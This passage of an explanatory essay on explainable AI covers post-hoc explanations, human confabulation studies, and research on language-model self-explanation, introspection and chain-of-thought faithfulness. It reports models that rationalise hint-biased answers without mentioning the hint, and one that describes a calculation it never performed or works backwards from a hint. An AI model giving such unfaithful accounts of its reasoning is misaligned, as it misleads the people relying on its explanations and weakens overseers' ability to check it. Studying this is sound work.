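2. A predictive model turns inputs into an output through numbers it learned from data, and no step in the calculation need correspond to a reason.
3. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, in a vocabulary that the designers of that procedure chose.

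Therefore, a post-hoc explanation is not the model reporting its reasons.

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and says, "Your debts are too high for your income." The applicant replies that a colleague with the same debts and income got a loan last week. The officer has to point to another difference or admit a mistake.

Now suppose a model makes the decision. It adds up several hundred numbers, and the total is above the bank's cutoff. A separate program then calculates that high debt contributed 0.375 to the score. If the applicant mentions the colleague, the program can only repeat the calculation. The program played no part in the decision, so deleting it would not change any applicant's score.

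The explanation can still be true and useful. A doctor can explain a fever, although a fever has no reasons. The SHAP values likewise explain, from outside the model, what produced the score.

Some models do contain steps that look like reasons. A single small decision tree might refuse a loan to everyone with a low income and high debt, a rule that a loan officer could defend. MYCIN's hand-written rules were similar. In such cases the reasons belong to the people who wrote the rule, or who read it and approved it. This is a good argument for inherently interpretable models, because someone at the bank can read the whole rule before taking responsibility for it.

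The premise about a second procedure also has exceptions. A logistic regression needs no second procedure to explain it. A language model that explains its own answer uses the same network for the answer and the explanation, so only experiments can show how accurate the explanation is. A second procedure is also not a defect in itself. Miller recommends that systems keep a separate, more abstract model of their own decision-making purely for explanation, even if it is only approximate.

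But the designers decide what the second procedure is for. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better. The applicant would then have no way of knowing that the designers had put plausibility ahead of faithfulness.

### Translation and compression

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation of a prediction as a translation from the language of computation into the language of practice. A doctor or loan officer must be able to use the explanation in their work. Someone has to choose the translation, and Sarkar argues that a mathematical definition doesn't make that choice neutral. Everyone who runs the same formula gets the same numbers, but a person chose that formula over others.

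Explanations also compress the model, because people can take in only so much information, however large the model is. An ensemble of 300 trees, each six splits deep, has up to 300 × 64 = 19,200 final values. A SHAP explanation with ten features reduces them to ten numbers. If the bank moved to 3,000 such trees, the explanation would still have only ten numbers for up to 192,000 values. Sarkar concludes that explanations must lose more detail as models grow, because anything short of a complete listing of the model's parameters and internal activity leaves something out.

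This is true of explanations that try to summarise the whole calculation, but judging the problem by the model's size alone makes it seem worse than it is. Sarkar mentions the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could do equally well if trained alone. And however large the model is, the bank can still answer a specific question by running it again.

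People also leave out most of the detail when they explain something. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains being late by saying that the bus was cancelled. That is enough, because a speaker can judge from the question and the situation what to leave out. A standard attribution method, by contrast, leaves out the same kinds of detail whatever the applicant wanted to know.

Follow-up questions about training are also hard to answer because training sets have grown so large. Miller's imaginary program could cite its training examples, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from roughly 245 billion words. Sarkar estimates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them all. The company that deploys a model may not have its training data. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course without mentioning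 the valley.

### People also invent reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often can't state their reasons, although the argument so far assumes they can. In one experiment, by Zimbardo and colleagues, participants received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some heard that the research was very important, while others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The second time, participants with the weaker justification learned faster and reacted less to the shocks physically, as if they had decided the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

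In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had participants write essays against their own opinions. Participants who felt free to refuse typically moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. They are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If so, a person's explanation is itself a kind of post-hoc account.

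The best-known evidence is the stocking case, in which shoppers compared items of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, whichever item was there. They said they chose for qualities such as the fabric, and none mentioned the position.

This conclusion remains disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper might correctly report liking the feel of the right-hand item without knowing that its position had made it more appealing. The stated reason would be sincere and accurate, but it would not fully explain what caused the choice. Other critics reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes.

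The stocking case also can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, since some people would have chosen the right-hand item anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could detect such mistakes in individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, and asked why the participant had chosen it.

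Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike made no difference. Participants defended the wrong face with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they did their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*.

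Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not how often people invent reasons for their actual choices. Some participants mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen, so their explanations still partly reflected the real choice. Choosing between two strangers' faces is also a quick decision with nothing at stake, unlike a loan decision that an officer has to document.

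### How people score on NIST's principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four standards for AI systems and then examines how well people meet them.

| Principle | What an explainable system should do | How people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | They can, but putting a judgement into words can make it less accurate |
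| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended audience understands | Forensic scientists often confuse or mislead jurors |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect how it reached the output | Their accounts don't reliably match their mental processes |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only in conditions it was designed for and when confident enough | They misjudge their ability compared with others, but can judge better than chance whether a particular answer is right |

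The drawbacks of putting a judgement into words are clearest for skills that have become automatic. People are poor at spotting lies when they have to say outright whether someone is lying, but they can do better when a test measures their impression indirectly. An experienced loan officer might likewise assess applications well but explain those assessments poorly.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that people meet the four principles only to a limited extent, and they offer this as a benchmark for AI. The benchmark is useful, but none of the principles requires that anyone be able to challenge the explanation, or that later decisions be consistent with it. These two features of human explanation matter most to the argument above.

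### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that it is unfair to demand more transparency from machines than from people, who are also opaque. In their view, people justify actions by citing beliefs and goals, and explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form instead of describing a system's internal structure. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a hiring committee, which might report that a candidate lacks relevant experience but would not describe what happened in its members' brains.

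Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that equal transparency isn't enough if what remains hidden is more dangerous. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so we know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems learn from very different data and have different goals, and may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. For example, a model trained on the medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers predicted the outcome may use those numbers, whereas a doctor almost certainly wouldn't.

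Hill's reply justifies checking models more closely, although familiar human prejudices also do serious harm. It also counts against the solution Zerilli and colleagues propose, because if a model relies on something strange, an explanation in terms of ordinary human reasons may hide what a developer needs to find.

One advantage of models is that a bank can run one on 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. It cannot do that with a loan officer, who would get tired and notice the pattern. Researchers who want to know how a person decided have to rely on methods such as eye-tracking, brain recordings or asking people to think aloud. *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, by Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, describes all of these methods as incomplete or unreliable.

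### Why an invented reason can still bind a person

The best reply to the charge of a double standard is that giving a reason changes what a person does next. In a follow-up to the face experiment, participants saw the same pairs again and tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. Many accepted the false answer as theirs, and the change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for that answer.

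A loan officer might refuse someone on a hunch and sincerely believe the reason was a short work history. That explanation is wrong about what caused the refusal. But the officer has told colleagues that short work histories matter, and they will object if the next applicant with one gets a loan. If the officer takes that objection seriously, work history becomes a real cause of later decisions. An explanation program normally has no such effect on a model. If it wrongly attributes a prediction to age when the prediction depended on something correlated with age, it will keep making that mistake until a developer notices.

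This advantage depends on somebody checking. If nobody at the bank compares two of the officer's files, an invented reason can hide a prejudice for years. The advantage also supports only the premise that others can question people about their reasons and hold them to what they said, not the claim that people accurately report what caused their decisions.

An applicant can also hold the bank, though not the model, to a model's explanation. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been £5,000. The bank could promise to lend on those terms for the next six months, other things being equal, even if it retrains the model. The applicant could then rely on the explanation as they would on a loan officer's word.

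## What language models can say about their own workings

Suppose a bank has a language model read each loan application and recommend a decision. A refused applicant can ask the model why, object that a colleague with the same debts got a loan, and get a fluent reply each time. A *self-explanation* is text a language model writes to explain its own answer. Because a language model works by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, it could write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation, like the text generator that learned to imitate people's explanations. This is possible even though the same network writes both the recommendation and the explanation, which seems to remove the main difference between a model's explanation and a person's reasons.

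### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a biasing feature, such as a hint at one of the answers. If the feature reliably changes the answer, it must have influenced the model, and the researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind in 2023. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises their result: models rationalised the biased answers without acknowledging the bias. A bank's model might likewise refuse an applicant because of a stray note in the file, such as "probably a bad risk", but explain the refusal entirely by the applicant's debts.

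Planting a cause shows that a model's explanation left something out, but researchers have to look inside the model to see how it reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

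Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Nothing in that training forces the explanations to match the method. Other models have developed their own methods too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. The researchers propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles turning the hand of a clock.

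### Sarkar's argument that self-explanation is impossible

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such failures result from how models generate text. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. An explanation of the mechanism would need to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity that produced the answer. If the model can't access that information while it writes, its explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

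Sarkar calls the resulting text an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. The danger is that people mistake it for a real explanation. In one case, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT said the case was real, and the lawyers submitted a brief containing invented cases. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. These arguments can still help a user judge whether the answer is right.

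The argument depends on the model having no access to information about its own processing, which isn't obviously true. In current language models, a mechanism called attention lets the processing of later words draw on *activations*, the numbers the network computed internally, from earlier words. Some traces of how the model reached its answer could therefore be available when it writes the explanation, but only experiments can show whether it uses them.

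### Planting a concept inside the model

*Introspection* here means reporting one's own internal states by access to them, and not by inference from what an outsider could see. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2025, sets four requirements for a model's report about itself:

- **Accuracy:** the report must be true.
- **Grounding:** the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a "transformer" because its training taught it to do so fails this requirement.
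- **Internality:** the model must not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must register something about the state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates a network until it produces the word "love", the sentence "I am thinking about love" may only be that impulse coming out.

To test these, Lindsey planted concepts in Anthropic's Claude models:

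1. Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the numbers for bread to the activations while the model processes the question and answers it.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then names bread or something close to it.

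The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and layer (one of the successive stages of processing in a network). Without an injection, it never reported one in 100 trials. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result.

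In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful reports contained details that Lindsey could not verify, such as a claim that the thought felt intense. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

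Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. This was wrong about who had written the word, but the reply depended on the model's earlier internal state and not just on the text.

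Models can also mistake the source of a concept they report. Lindsey found that models could usually copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected during that sentence. But when *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, the models frequently reported the injected concept as something visible in the real picture they were shown.

### What the injection test leaves open

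In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results don't yet establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say must meet two conditions. The first is *privileged access*, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning the report must come from a representation of another internal state, such as "my normal state was altered". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would often be right but would meet only the first condition.

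Some earlier experiments fail even that test. Ji-An and colleagues computed a number from a model's activations as it read a sentence and labelled the sentence high or low. They showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Labelling it correctly seemed to require access to the model's own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words of the sentence, before the network had processed them, and these matched or beat the model. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

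They found the same problem in a study of conflicting facts, in which a prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they held each belief. On one measure, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

Lindsey's test does require privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But it is unclear what the model detects, because "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third condition, which they call "gaslight".

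| Condition | What the researchers change | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No intervention |
| Injection | The activations | Intervention on the activations |
| Gaslight | The prompt, which tells the model it is obsessed with a concept | Intervention on the text |

When the models could choose only between "injected thought" and "no intervention", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B performed roughly as Claude had, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. That alone proves little, since neither option fits a gaslight trial. The version with all three options gives better evidence, and in it Llama performed near chance and chose "activations" too often, while Qwen strongly favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

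These experiments didn't include the Claude models, which outside researchers can't study in this way. The results also count against a stronger claim than Lindsey's. Lindsey allows that a model may register only that a thought is unusual in its context, which is close to what Singh and colleagues think is happening. They disagree with Lindsey more about what to call this ability than about what the models do. They agree that Lindsey defines it functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests.

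### The parts of the network behind a report

If a report of an injection is more than a guess, something inside the network must connect the injection to the report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for this connection in models whose internals are public. They found that one group of internal features responds to many kinds of injection and suppresses a second group that otherwise makes the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms, so a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

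Training strongly affects a model's ability to detect its own thoughts. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model learned to tell the two cases apart during preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one. Models also learn to deny having thoughts. When researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a trained tendency not to answer.

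In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a test that needs no judge to interpret free-form answers. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which word they had altered. They scored only the first piece of text in the answer, so the model could not pick up clues from its own output.

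| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, a set of 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. Replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often. Redirecting the router heads' attention to a different word tended to change the answer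 to that word. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because the researchers could control them by changing these heads.

By contrast, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) found that most models did not report changes to their activations, even when those changes were detectable. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. An altered run had a 50.07% chance of getting a higher detection score than an unaltered one, practically the same as a coin toss. Yet in the two models Ferrara had calibrated most carefully, a simple classifier that read the activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 test cases right.

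Zou and colleagues tuned the injections for each model and gave it ten candidate words, while Ferrara asked a more open question with less preparation. Explaining a loan decision is closer to Ferrara's setting, since nobody tells the model where in its activations to look.

A model may need little self-knowledge to locate a change in its own activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a model read nine sentences and identify the one where they had injected a change into its activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The model reached 89.6% before any assistant training. The classifier did better than chance even on untrained networks with random weights. An injection evidently leaves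 an easily detected trace, so a model that learns to report it need not have broader access to its own reasoning.

### Reports of a learned preference

Injected concepts are also artificial. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied something closer to a reason. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes, including noise and price, so the model could not work out the weights from common sense. The training data contained only choices, not the weights. Later, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

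| Stage of training | Match between choices and hidden weights | Match between stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns show correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. At the earlier stage the model chose well but described its choices badly. With more training on choices alone, its descriptions became fairly accurate. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose, but this training never made their descriptions accurate, and two of them ended up giving descriptions that tended to contradict their choices.

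Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately on itself and one that did not. They used integrated gradients to score how much each added part of a network contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But all the accurate models started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so other effects of the extra training may account for some of the difference.

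### Whether self-explanations predict behaviour

A refused applicant doesn't need to know about attention heads. A more useful question is whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was

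(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the result would be 30%, because their error rate would have fallen by 30%, from 20% to 14%. Across the 18 models, the results ranged from 11% to 37%. These self-explanations were therefore informative on average, in the sense used earlier for local explanations.

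Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better for all five families of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%, or roughly nine-tenths as many.

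The advantage does not extend to every kind of self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites work by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Models could predict their own temperature no better than they could predict another model's.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models rarely learn to report their own processing, developers could train them to do it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. Such models also learn from little data, matching a simple comparison method with 0.8% of the training examples. But according to the paper, models don't always start with this ability and must acquire it through training.

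Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions containing a hint, recorded whether its answer changed when the hint was removed, and trained it to predict this. Although they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, it still drifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it was learning from became out of date.

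The researchers then looked at cases where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations. The model usually described the new behaviour, whereas a model that had only memorised its training examples should have described the old. The same happened in two other tasks.

| Task | What the model imagines removing or changing | Explanation matched current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint at an answer | 79% |
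| Moral judgements of people's stories | An instruction that frames the story in the first or third person | 82% |
| Requests the model might refuse | A description of the user's role | 63% |

The effect depended on the training. Without the penalty for drifting, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. In another version, the researchers kept updating the training explanations but deliberately made some wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour, and accuracy fell sharply at 60% or below. Yet the effect still appeared when every training explanation came from a Llama model whose explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues also report that tests of different learning rates gave evidence against agreement alone explaining the effect, so the exact conditions remain unclear.

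The explanations seemed to depend on some of the same internal processes as the behaviour. When the researchers altered activations at different points in the network, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty.

This is a promising way to keep explanations up to date when a developer retrains a model. But each model learned to answer only one type of question, and the question named the feature to consider. A refused applicant asks which of many features mattered, which is harder to answer. Someone who already suspects that a particular hint affected the answer can remove it and run the model again to check.

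### Written reasoning before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt to the written steps and from there to the answer, with none passing directly from the prompt to the answer.

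Tests with planted hints show that models take shortcuts. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models trained to reason mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. An account that omits the hint isn't always false, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes a later argument that the written steps may be incomplete because the model has a limited budget for writing them. Mayne and colleagues add that hints sway newer models less often, so these tests reveal less about them.

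A model's answer depends on its written steps more for some problems than for others. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude computed the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When the prompt hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to that answer.

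Other studies fit this pattern. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it, but it can also be "performative", with the model writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem takes more computation and when developers have tuned the model for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended not to rely on the steps they wrote.

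A language model may be unable to produce a long proof without writing out the steps, so the steps probably affect the result. But it may not need written steps to make a lending recommendation based on ten facts, and it could write a page of careful reasoning that had little effect on the recommendation. This is a problem for a bank that wants to use that reasoning to explain its decision.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a practical check of a model's stated reasoning. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the reasoning and runs the model again with the new prompt. If high debt was the stated reason for a recommendation, lowering the debt should change the recommendation in the way the reasoning implies. If it doesn't, the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. Passing the check shows that the stated factor mattered,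 but doesn't rule out the influence of an unmentioned one.

### Which readings of "a model cannot explain itself" survive

The injection experiments show that what a language model writes about itself can depend on what happened inside it, at least for some models and some states. This refutes the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, that such dependence is impossible. The argument still describes what happens when a model fails to use the traces available to it, as Claude did with addition.

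A model's self-explanations help to predict its behaviour. But another model's explanations help nearly as much, so most of that usefulness is not evidence of introspection.

A weaker claim still holds, namely that a model's explanation of a particular answer is not reliable enough to accept without checking. Better models may need fewer checks, and training can improve their reports, but readers can't tell from fluency which reports are accurate. Whether models lack second-order representations of their own states remains open. Singh and colleagues say only that the evidence for such representations is insufficient, and the components found so far could belong to a simpler detector of unusual activity.

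Even a perfectly accurate self-explanation would not commit a language model to using the same reasons in later cases, whereas a loan officer's explanation can commit the officer. If the model starts a new conversation for each applicant, it has no record of its earlier explanations unless the bank supplies them.

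## When explanations exceed what people can take in

A bank could send a refused applicant the SHAP values of all 200 features in its model, each one correct, clearly labelled and compared with a stated reference. Few applicants would read the whole list. *Information overload* occurs when more information makes a person's judgement slower or worse, and even a correct explanation can cause it.

Overload differs from ambiguity and unfaithfulness. An ambiguous explanation supports incompatible conclusions however long someone studies it, and an unfaithful one misdescribes the model. An explanation that is only too long would inform a loan officer who had time to read it, but an officer with two minutes skips half of it. Removing information can fix overload, but it can't correct an unfaithful explanation and may make an ambiguous one more ambiguous.

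The number of features in an explanation doesn't show whether it will overload people. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But one item can combine several pieces of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA. Researchers therefore have to look for the limit by experiment, varying the amount of accurate information people see and measuring how quickly and how well they perform.

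### Transparent models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a weighted sum of the features. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

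The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group that worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who saw a model's weights corrected its mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

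Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Among those participants, seeing the weights made essentially no difference.

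These results are good evidence that people missed the error because they overlooked the layout, since they could correct the error once they noticed the layout. They are weaker evidence that the amount of information caused the oversight, because some of the people who saw weights saw only two, and a note about an unusual layout would help anyone who had overlooked it for any reason. The group that saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, which is more direct support. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they went back to the first two experiments with overload in mind, so it still needs an experiment designed to test it.

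The model in these experiments was inherently interpretable, so its weights completely and accurately described how it worked. An unfaithful explanation therefore can't be the reason people missed the errors.

### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slowed readers the most. Their participants used sets of if-then rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, who were chosen so that people would not rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien who is nodding when it is sunny wants vegetables and grains. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

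The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. New concepts added about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer, and extra length added about 10, while repeated conditions made no significant difference. The results were similar for meals and medicines and across all three tasks. An earlier report on the same research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that almost every added complication slowed responses.

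A bank that wants to shorten its explanations might therefore be wrong to invent a term like "credit stability score" and define it in a footnote, because the reader may find two more lines of plain facts easier to follow. Familiar terms are different because the reader doesn't have to learn them. Lage's team cites work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them predict a program's output faster.

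Longer explanations might be worth the extra reading time if they push people to think more slowly and carefully, a possibility that Lage and her co-authors take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared textual and visual explanations in medical decision support, gives a reason to doubt this. The average time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with both kinds combined, but participants spent no longer on cases where the explanation was wrong than on cases where it was right. They apparently spent the extra time reading the explanation, with little sign that they slowed down when they should have questioned it.

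### How people cope with five features

Response times don't show how people use an explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 university students to think aloud as they guessed how a model would classify a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income. Each case had only five features. The students saw either no explanation, *importance bars* that showed how much each feature mattered, or *signed bars* that also showed which of the two answers each feature favoured. The researchers identified four strategies.

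| Strategy | What the person does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Watches a few features that seem to matter in general | Ignores the explanation of this case |
| Salient features | Finds the longest bars and recalls earlier cases with similar values | Depends on memory |
| Adding up | Weighs the bars for one answer against the bars for the other | With importance bars, the person has to guess the directions |
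| Bar patterns | Looks for patterns in the bar lengths alone | Ignores the feature values, which the bars depend on |

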